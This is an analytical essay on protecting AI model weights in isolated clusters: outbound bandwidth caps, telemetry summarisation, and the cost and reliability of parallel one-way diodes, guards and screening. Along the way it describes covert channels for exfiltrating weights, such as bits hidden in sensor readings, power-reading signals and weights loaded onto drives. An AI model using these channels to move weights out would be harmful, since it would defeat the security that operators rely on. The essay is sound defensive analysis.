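A guard can confirm that every telemetry record has the right format and a plausible value and still let the weights leak out. Malicious software could hide one bit of the weights in the last digit of each temperature or voltage reading, where it would look like ordinary noise. At 20 million readings a second, this would leak 20 Mbps, enough to carry out a terabyte in less than five days. A limit on telemetry volume restricts the leak even if no one detects the hidden data.

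The hardware can be simple. A serial connection running at 9,600 bits per second carries 960 bytes of data a second, excluding start and stop bits. Over a year this comes to about 30 gigabytes, which fits under the 50-gigabyte cap. The next common speed, 19,200 bits per second, would exceed it. The speed must be fixed in the hardware, because an intruder could change a software setting. A one-way connection of this kind would both block commands from outside and limit how much a thief could take.

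RAND adds that every interface to the outside should use simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. Such hardware suits fixed-format telemetry. If the cluster sends a record of the same length every minute, an intruder can't signal through the records' size or timing.

### The dispute over output limits

Some of RAND's interviewees thought output limits were extremely useful for preventing theft and that owners could introduce them without much effect on legitimate work. Others thought the limits would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. RAND described the debate as heated but still included output limits in its benchmark.

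The main argument for a cap, and the one behind the SL5 draft, is that a slow link protects large weights even when every other defence has failed. Sceptics can answer that the weights may not stay large, because developers keep finding ways to shrink models. RAND concedes that the approach may become untenable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. An attacker could also get the weights out in other ways, such as by carrying them out on a disk. These are good reasons to set a low cap and combine it with other defences, but they don't show that a cap is useless for today's large models.

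The burden on legitimate work is a more serious objection. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows give people full access to the weights, including those that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model). Researchers would have to use such software inside the isolated network or give it up.

Serving a model to many users would be even harder. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that a group of 72 GPUs running a large model needs to exchange about 1.4 megabytes of tokens a second. If most of that is output, this one group would use up the 50-gigabyte allowance in RAND's example in about ten hours, so a busy inference service could hardly operate under that limit.

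In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues reply that laboratories should keep systems that need large amounts of data inside the enclave, and also process results there so that only the necessary part leaves. For inference, the laboratory could remove the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the answer. For research, a protected model could send out a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. They also propose monitoring the outgoing traffic and searching it for hidden data, with the hardware limit as the last resort.

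This reply is more convincing for training than for inference. Engineers can read and store a training run's telemetry on site, so most of its results don't have to leave the enclave. But an inference system with customers outside the enclave has to send its answers out. The interviewees may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of system in mind.

Anthropic has put a milder form of this idea into practice. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the places where its model weights are stored. These controls rely partly on detecting unusual bandwidth use and then blocking the traffic. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It reports that the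 controls also helped by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic was serving customers at the time, so output controls are compatible with commercial work at some level, but this doesn't show that a limit as low as 12.7 kbps would be.

### Fitting telemetry under the cap

The estimated telemetry of 2.6 Gbps has to shrink by a factor of about 200,000 to fit under 12.7 kbps. Compression at Summit's ratio would still leave the stream more than 27,000 times too large, so the cluster has to discard detail or keep it inside.

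Summit's engineers already reduce the volume of their telemetry by replacing every ten seconds of a sensor's readings with four numbers: the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. An isolated cluster can apply the same method to longer periods and larger groups of machines.

The next table shows a possible report for the same 100,000 accelerators, sent once a minute. It assumes 1,400 racks and one training step every ten seconds. All the quantities are illustrative.

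| Part of the report | How it is calculated | Bytes per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the whole cluster | 200 kinds of reading × 4 statistics × 4 bytes | 3,200 |
| Condition of each rack | 1,400 racks × 5 readings × 2 bytes | 14,000 |
| State of each accelerator | 100,000 × 2 bits, for four possible states | 25,000 |
| Training metrics | 6 steps × 200 numbers × 4 bytes | 4,800 |
| Alarms | Up to 100 × 64 bytes | 6,400 |
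| **Total** | | **53,400** |

The raw telemetry takes up 19.2 gigabytes a minute, about 360,000 times as much as the report. The report needs 7.1 kbps, which is 56 per cent of the cap and just fits through the 9,600-bit-per-second serial connection. Even an intruder who replaced every byte of the report with weights would need more than 35 years to send out a terabyte.

If the owners followed RAND's advice and treated the weights as ten times smaller, the cap would fall to 1.3 kbps. The cluster could then send the same report every six minutes. Sending alarms immediately and the rest less often would be better, because operators need to know about a coolant leak sooner than that.

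The report leaves about 60 megabytes of the daily allowance for all other output, including extra detail about a fault. One second of full profiling data from a single GPU is 100 megabytes, which would take about 40 hours to send. One second of data from 10,000 GPUs is a terabyte, as much as the weights. A continuous link that could send such traces out in a reasonable time could send the weights out just as quickly.

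### What operators and maintenance staff would lose

From this report, an engineer outside the enclave could see that a rack was overheating, a particular accelerator had stopped, or the model's error had suddenly risen, but often not why. One slow processor can hold up thousands of others, and finding the cause may require traces from many of them. The engineer couldn't retrieve those traces, search the logs or follow one machine second by second.

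All of this remains possible inside the enclave. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a standard layout for high-performance computing in which auditing and system monitoring run in a management zone within the system. An isolated cluster could keep its dashboards, logs and traces in such a zone. Automated analysis like that in *ARGUS*, which looks for abnormal periods and slow processors, could run there too. The one-way log network that RAND recommends could also be inside the protected area, where its traffic would not count towards the cap as long as the network had no outside connection.

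Engineers would then have to work inside the enclave too. Remote screen access wouldn't avoid the cap on outgoing data, because the screen image has to leave the enclave. A 10 Mbps video stream would be nearly 800 times the cap.

Owl Cyber Defense's blog post *How Can SIEM Work with Air-Gapped Networks?* names duplicate staff as the main cost of keeping the data inside, since somebody has to be on duty there day and night. Owl has an interest in the argument because it sells diodes for sending such data out, but the cost is real. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays. The SL5 draft requires two-person supervision in protected areas, which could double that number, and allows unescorted access only to people who have passed its most thorough vetting.

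Owl also points out that raw logs can reveal how a network is built, and that filtering data before it leaves helps conceal this. A laboratory that sent only summaries would gain this protection even without a cap.

Detailed traces could still leave on encrypted disks, which the SL5 draft allows for transfers larger than the cap. But a disk that can hold 100 gigabytes of traces can also hold 100 gigabytes of weights. The laboratory would need people to check the contents, and they would find it as hard as a guard would to detect data hidden among noisy readings. Disks are therefore suitable for investigating an occasional difficult fault, but not for daily work.

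Outside maintenance staff would lose the most. To find a fault, the maker of a processor or network switch might normally ask for full logs or connect remotely. The operator of an isolated cluster could send the maker only a fault code and a short description, and would have to bring in a supervised engineer for anything more. That engineer couldn't plug in a diagnostic laptop, because at SL5 RAND would forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical production problem. Repairs would take longer, and expensive processors might stand idle in the meantime.

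Contractors who maintain the cooling and electrical supply could keep more of their usual access. Guo and Tomlinson treat these systems as separate from the computing environment. If pumps, chillers and transformers have no data connection to the servers, the laboratory can send out their telemetry without creating a fast route for stealing the weights. Malicious software could still leak data by varying the processors' workload to encode a message in the building's power readings. At one bit a second, it would leak about 4 megabytes a year, which is far too little for the weights but enough for a password or a few lines of secret code.

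## Whether many devices in parallel close the gap

A laboratory would need 45 diodes rated at 10 Gbps, or five rated at 100 Gbps, to bring 100 petabytes into an isolated cluster in 30 days. Either set would fit in a few racks and cost very little compared with the cluster. Noticing when a diode has failed is harder, as is inspecting data at the rate that many diodes can carry it. Extra devices do not help with outbound transfers.

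### The number of devices

The number of devices is:

N = ⌈Q ÷ (u × R)⌉ + s

Q is the required rate, R is the rated bandwidth of one device, u is the usable share of that bandwidth, and s is the number of spares. The brackets mean the result is rounded up. The unrounded value, Q ÷ (u × R), is the gap ratio.

The table applies this to the four inbound scenarios, listing the low and high ends of the range for outside storage separately. It assumes that 70 per cent of the rated bandwidth is usable and excludes spares.

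| Scenario | Required rate | Gap ratio for one 10 Gbps diode | Diodes at 1 Gbps | Diodes at 10 Gbps | Diodes at 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 terabytes of text over 90 days | 0.12 Gbps | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 petabytes in 30 days | 31 Gbps | 4.4 | 45 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 petabytes in 30 days | 309 Gbps | 44 | 441 | 45 | 5 |
| Storage left outside, low end | 100 Gbps | 14 | 143 | 15 | 2 |
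| Storage left outside, high end | 1 Tbps | 143 | 1,429 | 143 | 15 |

One 10 Gbps diode is fast enough for text but too slow for the other scenarios. A longer deadline proportionally reduces the number of diodes needed. Transferring 10 petabytes over 90 days takes two diodes, and 100 petabytes takes 15.

The 70 per cent figure lies between 86.5 per cent, which the formula for headers and repair data gives, and 62 per cent, which Story and den Besten measured with their fastest fully reliable setting. It may be too high for some products. OPSWAT says in its transfer guide that a gigabit licence allows file transfer at 500 Mbps, half the rated speed. If its 10 Gbps diodes also delivered half their rated speed, moving 10 petabytes in 30 days would take seven of them, and moving 100 petabytes would take 62. At 86.5 per cent, it would take four and 36.

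Some products fall between the speeds in the table. Packet Company's *PacketDIODE*, an appliance for large files, is rated at up to 20 Gbps, and 23 of them could carry the 100 petabytes. Owl Cyber Defense's 50 Gbps card kit would deliver 35 Gbps at 70 per cent of its rated speed, enough for one kit to bring in 10 petabytes in a month.

### Guards in parallel

The same calculation for guards uses inspected throughput. The next table uses three of the makers' published speeds without deducting 30 per cent. Two are for Everfox's High Speed Guard, at 9 Gbps for bulk data and 4 Gbps for files. The third is the lower reading of the Data Guard's file speed.

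| Scenario | Guards at 9 Gbps | Guards at 4 Gbps | Guards at 0.056 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 terabytes of text over 90 days | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 petabytes in 30 days | 4 | 8 | 556 |
| 100 petabytes in 30 days | 35 | 78 | 5,556 |
| Storage left outside, low end | 12 | 25 | 1,800 |
| Storage left outside, high end | 112 | 250 | 18,000 |

The same 10 petabytes need between four and 556 guards, depending on the guard and on how the data arrives. File size alone can account for much of this difference. At the 0.6 Gbps calculated earlier for 100-kilobyte files, 10 petabytes would need 52 guards. The same data packed into 10-gigabyte files would need four, so a laboratory should pack its files before buying more guards.

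Some makers measure inspection in files instead of bits. In *NATO Naval Force Achieves NCSC-Certified Cross Domain File Security*, Predoiu describes an OPSWAT system, built for an unnamed navy, that can process over a million files a day. If the average file is 1 megabyte, that is only 0.09 Gbps. Ten petabytes would be 5 million 2-gigabyte files, or about 167,000 a day for a month. That is well below a million, but the files would be far larger than a navy's usual documents and patches, and Predoiu doesn't give a rate in bytes.

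The search for harmful content, which takes place in staging, also has to run in parallel. If one AI processor can judge 1 megabyte of text a second, as assumed earlier, screening 10 petabytes in 30 days takes about 3,900 processors, and screening 100 petabytes takes about 39,000. Most of a 100-petabyte collection would be video, which may take more or less work per byte than text. At these volumes, a laboratory that screened everything with a model would spend far more on inspecting the data than on moving it, because 39,000 AI processors make up a large cluster and 45 diodes are a small purchase.

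If the storage stayed outside and the cluster read from it at 1 Tbps, screening everything in transit would take 125,000 processors, more than the 100,000 in the example cluster. The laboratory could avoid this by screening each file once and then protecting the stored copy from changes.

### Dividing the data

A diode with its own pair of proxies forms one lane. Training data mostly consists of separate files, which are easy to divide among lanes. The sending software can give each new file to the lane with the shortest queue. If each file is 2 gigabytes, 100 petabytes is 50 million files, or about 1.1 million for each of 45 lanes. Each file takes 2.3 seconds to send at 7 Gbps, so all the lanes would finish within a few seconds of each other.

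Spreading files across parallel lanes fails if the files are too large. A single 1-petabyte file would keep one lane busy for 13 days while the others stood idle. OPSWAT also advises users to split very large files before sending them, but its reason is that a large file can fill the receiver's buffer.

A continuous stream is harder to divide. The sender has to cut it into numbered blocks and send them over the lanes in turn, and the receiver has to hold any block that arrives before its predecessors. If the delays on the lanes differ by 50 milliseconds, a receiver that takes in 309 Gbps must hold about 1.9 gigabytes. If one lane stops for six seconds while a standby takes over, it must hold 232 gigabytes. Ordinary network equipment that bundles links often uses messages in both directions to determine which links are working. Diodes block the messages in one direction, so the laboratory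 has to fix the order of the lanes in advance.

A laboratory can avoid most of this by turning streams into files. A minute of high-definition video at 10 Mbps is a 75-megabyte file, and files can arrive in any order. Only the scenario that leaves storage outside needs a fast stream, because the training program waits for the data.

Using several channels on one device does not multiply its throughput. Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Talon Torrent 1U* describes an appliance whose 16 independent channels share a maximum throughput of 10 Gbps.

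### When a lane fails

Without a return path, the sender cannot detect that a lane has failed, so it keeps sending files there. At 7 Gbps, a failed lane loses 3.15 terabytes an hour.

A lane can also lose data while all its hardware is working. OPSWAT explains that when the destination cannot keep up, its receiving unit stores incoming files on disk, and when that disk is full, it drops new files silently. OPSWAT also sells a standby unit that takes over if the active one fails. Files waiting on the failed receiver are lost, and staff have to resend them by hand, so OPSWAT tells users to keep copies on the sending side.

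Adding lanes makes it more likely that at least one is down at any given moment. If each of 45 lanes works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all of them are working 95.6 per cent of the time (0.999⁴⁵). At least one is down for the other 4.4 per cent, or about 16 days a year.

Losing one diode's speed hardly matters for a bulk transfer. The 45 diodes carry 315 Gbps, and the 100-petabyte scenario needs 309 Gbps. If one diode failed on the first day and nobody replaced it, the other 44 would finish an hour and a half late, provided that the sender stopped using the failed lane. Missing data is a more serious problem, and the laboratory can protect against it by repeating data or coding it across lanes.

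BAE Systems sells paired links that use repetition. If a server, diode, network switch or whole site fails, the secondary system takes over in less than six seconds. Pairing all 45 lanes would take 90 diodes. Data would be lost only when both diodes in a pair were down, and at least one pair would be in that state 0.0045 per cent of the time.

Coding across lanes needs far fewer devices. The sender divides each block of data into 45 equal pieces, calculates two repair pieces from them, and sends each of the 47 pieces over its own lane. The receiver can rebuild the block from any 45 pieces. Data is lost only when three or more lanes are down at once, which happens 0.0016 per cent of the time, or about eight minutes a year. Two extra diodes with coding therefore protect the data better than 45 extra diodes with simple repetition. The repair packets that lidi and similar programs send within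 a lane do not give this protection, because they are lost too when the lane fails. None of the makers named so far appears to advertise coding across separate diodes, so the laboratory would probably have to write the software itself.

The figure of 99.9 per cent is an assumption, but OPSWAT publishes a mean time between failures of more than 50,000 hours for its Diode X. At exactly 50,000 hours, a diode would work 99.9 per cent of the time if staff repaired or replaced it within about 50 hours. With 45 lanes, a diode would fail every 46 days on average. If repairs took a week, at least one lane would be down 14 per cent of the time. Engineers may need supervision to enter an isolated cluster, so spare units should be stored inside.

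Lanes do not always fail independently. A power cut, a faulty software update or a storage fault in the staging area would stop all 45 together, and neither spares nor coding would help. If such events stopped all the lanes 0.1 per cent of the time, the laboratory would lose about nine hours a year however many lanes it had.

For training data, the laboratory could accept some losses and repair them later. OPSWAT recommends comparing an inventory of the source with an inventory of the destination. The sender could send a list of all files with their hashes over several lanes, and a program inside the cluster could identify which files were missing or damaged. A list of 1,000 missing files, at 4 bytes each, would take 4 kilobytes, well under the outbound cap. But sending it out would create the same feedback loop as any other list of missing data, unless a person read it and decided what to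 send again.

### Space, power and money

OPSWAT's Diode X consists of two units, each 1U high (the height of the thinnest standard server), and typically uses 150 watts. The next table assumes that each unit uses 150 watts, although OPSWAT's figure may cover both. It also assumes a price of $100,000 per diode, though Story and den Besten say commercial diodes can cost more. Makers seldom publish prices. Garland Technology, for example, gives the price of its 100 Gbps box only on request.

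The last two columns compare the diodes with a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. They use the earlier rough guess of 150 megawatts for its power and an assumed cost of $3 billion, or $30,000 per accelerator.

| Diodes | Height in racks | Power | Cost | Share of the cluster's power | Share of the cluster's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10U | 1.5 kW | $0.5 million | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 45 | 90U | 13.5 kW | $4.5 million | 0.009% | 0.15% |
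| 143 | 286U | 43 kW | $14 million | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 1,429 | 2,858U | 429 kW | $143 million | 0.3% | 4.8% |

A common rack holds 42U, so 45 diodes would fill a little over two racks and 143 would fill seven. Only the last row would be a burden, and no laboratory would choose it, because it uses 1 Gbps diodes to carry 1 Tbps. Even if each diode cost $1 million, 45 would add 1.5 per cent to the cost of the cluster.

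Faster hardware saves space. The five 100 Gbps kits that Owl would supply for 100 petabytes need only ten servers. The four connections in one Garland box, running at 70 per cent of capacity, would carry 280 Gbps, just short of the 309 Gbps required. The laboratory would therefore need two boxes, plus its own proxy servers.

Owl Cyber Defense warns in *Addressing Secure Cross Domain Log Data Aggregation for DCO CSfC* that tens or hundreds of separate one-way appliances quickly exceed the space, power and money of even well-funded programmes, and that operators have to configure each one. The company was promoting a product that replaces these appliances. Its warning also concerns devices that each connect a different network to a monitoring centre and so need their own settings. A laboratory's lanes would all join the same two domains, so one configuration could serve them all. A frontier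 laboratory also has a much larger budget than most government programmes.

### Installations in use

No public account seems to give the total rate of many diodes or guards running in parallel at a working installation. Everfox claims in *Infinite Security, One Data Flow* that customers can easily add diodes for more throughput, but it doesn't give a number of diodes or a rate. Owl lists training AI models among the uses of its fast diodes, but it doesn't name a customer. The example in its brochure moves research out of classified networks for further computing, whereas a training corpus has to move into an isolated cluster.

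The best-documented one-way link into large computers belongs to Livermore Computing, the supercomputing centre of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. Users of its unclassified systems put files in a folder, and a transfer service queues them within five minutes and sends them over the link to the classified side. They typically arrive after 10 to 15 minutes. The service sends batches in the order it receives them, and users have to check that their files have arrived.

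Livermore Computing gives the capacity of this service as 1 terabyte, which appears to be its storage space, not a rate. A second service, in which staff copy files to tape and carry the tapes across, has a capacity of 3 terabytes and usually takes up to four hours. Moving a full 3 terabytes in four hours would average 1.7 Gbps. For transfers into the classified network, Livermore Computing tells users to choose tape only for a one-time transfer of a very large amount of data.

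The Livermore service shows that people can do serious supercomputing behind a modest one-way link. It is weaker evidence about AI training, because a simulation can generate huge amounts of data from a small input, while training a model requires a large dataset as input.

Some products put many lanes in one box. Owl's XD Matrix has up to 32 separate one-way inputs of 1 Gbps each. It combines them in groups of eight, and each group has one or two outputs of up to 10 Gbps. One box could thus take in at most 32 Gbps, but Owl designed it for logs and doesn't report a measured total.

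Engineers designing other kinds of boundary device also expect to use many of them. Cankaya and colleagues note that several of their proposed fingerprinting devices could share the links of one data centre. They cite Google's Espresso network as evidence that processing traffic packet by packet at terabit speeds has to be spread over many machines. In their design, this processing might happen within each group of a few thousand processors instead of at a single gateway. They have specified the device but not built it.

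### Shared flaws, approvals and exposed software

Forty-five diodes of the same design share any flaw in it, so an attacker who found a way to send data backwards through one could do it through all of them, though one would be enough. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the design has such a flaw, the chance is still 1 per cent with 45 copies.

Buying from several makers can increase the risk of a leak. With three designs in parallel, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one leaks is almost 3 per cent. Different designs improve security when they are connected in series, because data would have to get back through all of them. Two such diodes would reduce the chance to 0.01 per cent if their flaws were independent. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle, which they take from an NSA rule, to the encryption devices on links between sites. Waterfall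 Security, a maker of one-way gateways, recommends the same for firewalls in successive layers.

Doubling every lane in this way would raise the number of diodes from 45 to 90, which would cost only about $9 million at the assumed price. Using different makers' diodes in parallel lanes can still help with reliability, because a faulty update from one maker would stop only some of the lanes. A laboratory that wants both benefits could build every lane from the same two makes of diode in series and install updates on a few lanes at a time.

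The second objection is that each installation may need its own approval. If an assessor took a week for each lane, 45 lanes would take most of a year, far longer than the 30-day transfer they were meant for. But a product evaluation covers the device model, so 45 copies do not need 45 evaluations. BAE Systems says, for instance, that its XTS Diode was the first one-way device that the NCDSMO and the NSA named as compliant with Raise the Bar. Site approval is less certain, because an assessor could reasonably treat 45 identical lanes between the same two domains as one system but doesn't have to.

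The naval system described by Predoiu supports the more hopeful view. British authorities certified its design, and other branches of the same organisation can adopt it without designing it again. This is OPSWAT's account of its own success, and Predoiu doesn't say how many branches have adopted the design or how long their approvals took.

A private laboratory may not need government approval. Thiergart and colleagues let a company's chief security officer or site manager act as the accrediting authority for secure buildings. They list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. In either case, no existing product evaluation would cover software that codes data across lanes.

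The third objection is that more lanes mean more software exposed to hostile input. Each lane has a receiving proxy inside the cluster, and someone who has planted malicious data may be able to take over that proxy. But the same 100 petabytes, with the same amount of hostile data, cross the boundary whether they use one lane or 45. The 45 proxies also run the same program, so an attacker has no new code to attack. Staff do have more machines to patch and watch, and one forgotten machine could be enough to let an attacker in. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight to a server, 45 more servers are an increase of 0.4 per cent.

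Splitting data across lanes and recombining it requires new software that takes input from every lane. A laboratory can keep this software small by sending each file over a single lane and accepting occasional losses. Error-correction coding across lanes protects the data better but requires a more complicated program at the most exposed point.

Guards and scanners contain much more software than diodes. Waterfall Security reports that even the least sensitive government networks should scan incoming files with four anti-malware products in parallel, and that sensitive sites may use as many as 16 or 20. Each product has different code with its own flaws, so running several in parallel gives an attacker more to attack. Running them in the staging area is safer, because a compromised scanner there has no access to the weights. A compromised scanner could still wrongly approve a file, which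 is a good reason to require several products to agree.

Parallel guards can also require further devices. Under the latest Raise the Bar rules, US government bodies must send the logs of every cross-domain solution to a monitoring centre, and Owl Cyber Defense says each solution needs its own one-way device to do so. Thirty-five guards would then need 35 more diodes, or two boxes like the XD Matrix. The rule does not apply to private laboratories.

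### Why more devices do not help outbound

RAND's example cap applies to all continuous outbound connections combined. If a cluster may send 12.7 kbps and has 45 outward diodes, each may average only 282 bits per second. Without the cap, 45 diodes at 7 Gbps each could send out a terabyte of weights in 25 seconds.

A second outward link can still be useful as a backup. A laboratory could replace a single 9,600-bit-per-second serial connection with two at 4,800 without changing the total amount of data a thief could send. If the laboratory sent its one-minute status report of 53,400 bytes over both, the report would take almost two minutes but would still arrive if one link failed.

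The SL5 draft caps each weight enclave separately, so keeping copies of a model in several enclaves weakens the protection. If four enclaves held the same terabyte of weights and each could send out 50 gigabytes a year, a thief inside all four could take a different quarter from each and have the whole model in five years instead of 20. To keep the original protection, the laboratory would have to divide one allowance among all the enclaves that hold the same model.

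### Carrying drives in

A laboratory could also load the data onto encrypted drives in the staging area and carry them into the cluster. Solid-state drives of 122.88 terabytes have been on sale since 2025. Eighty-two of these would hold 10 petabytes, and 814 would hold 100 petabytes. Makers have announced drives with twice that capacity, which would halve both numbers.

If each drive writes at 3 gigabytes a second, it fills in 11.4 hours. If the cluster can read it at 7 gigabytes a second, unloading takes 4.9 hours. With eight hours for packing, transport and security checks, 10 petabytes could arrive in about a day, at an average rate of more than 900 Gbps. These speeds are assumptions, and the result depends on loading all 82 drives at once, which would require the staging area's storage to supply 246 gigabytes a second, or nearly 2 Tbps.

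With slower storage, drives lose much of this advantage because the data has to be copied twice, once onto the drives and once off them. Suppose the storage on each side can handle 39 gigabytes a second, about as much as 45 diodes carry. Loading and unloading the drives then take nearly three days each. Including the eight hours for transport, the average is about 150 Gbps. The 45 diodes would finish in under three days, because the cluster writes the data to its own storage as it arrives. Couriers could narrow the difference by carrying the drives in batches, so that some were unloading while others were still loading.

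Drives are much faster than five diodes, which would take 26 days, but they save weeks only if the data has already been screened or the laboratory has enough computing to screen it in a few days. Screening 10 petabytes with 3,900 processors takes 30 days, and the last file cannot leave staging until the screening ends. Five diodes can send each file as soon as it passes, so they would finish almost as soon as the screening did.

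Drives also pose security risks that an inward diode does not. A drive contains a small processor with its own software, which an attacker could have altered, and it can carry data in both directions. Encryption prevents a thief from reading a stolen drive, but does not prevent an insider from loading weights onto one. A single drive could hold more than a hundred copies of a one-terabyte set of weights. The safest rule is that no drive leaves the cluster until it has been shredded. The laboratory could keep the drives as part of the cluster's storage, which would also save the time needed to unload them.

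The SL5 draft accepts carried drives in principle, but a laboratory that strictly followed RAND's ban on connecting outside devices would have to treat each drive as new hardware and inspect it like a new server.

Isolated supercomputing centres have used both methods. *A Data Storage Diode* (Riaux, 2020) lists controlled copies on drives and a direct optical link to a nearby secure data centre as ways for such centres to send data out. Livermore Computing's advice to reserve tape for very large one-time transfers suggests a similar division for an AI cluster. Drives would suit the first delivery, and diodes the data and software that arrive every day after that.
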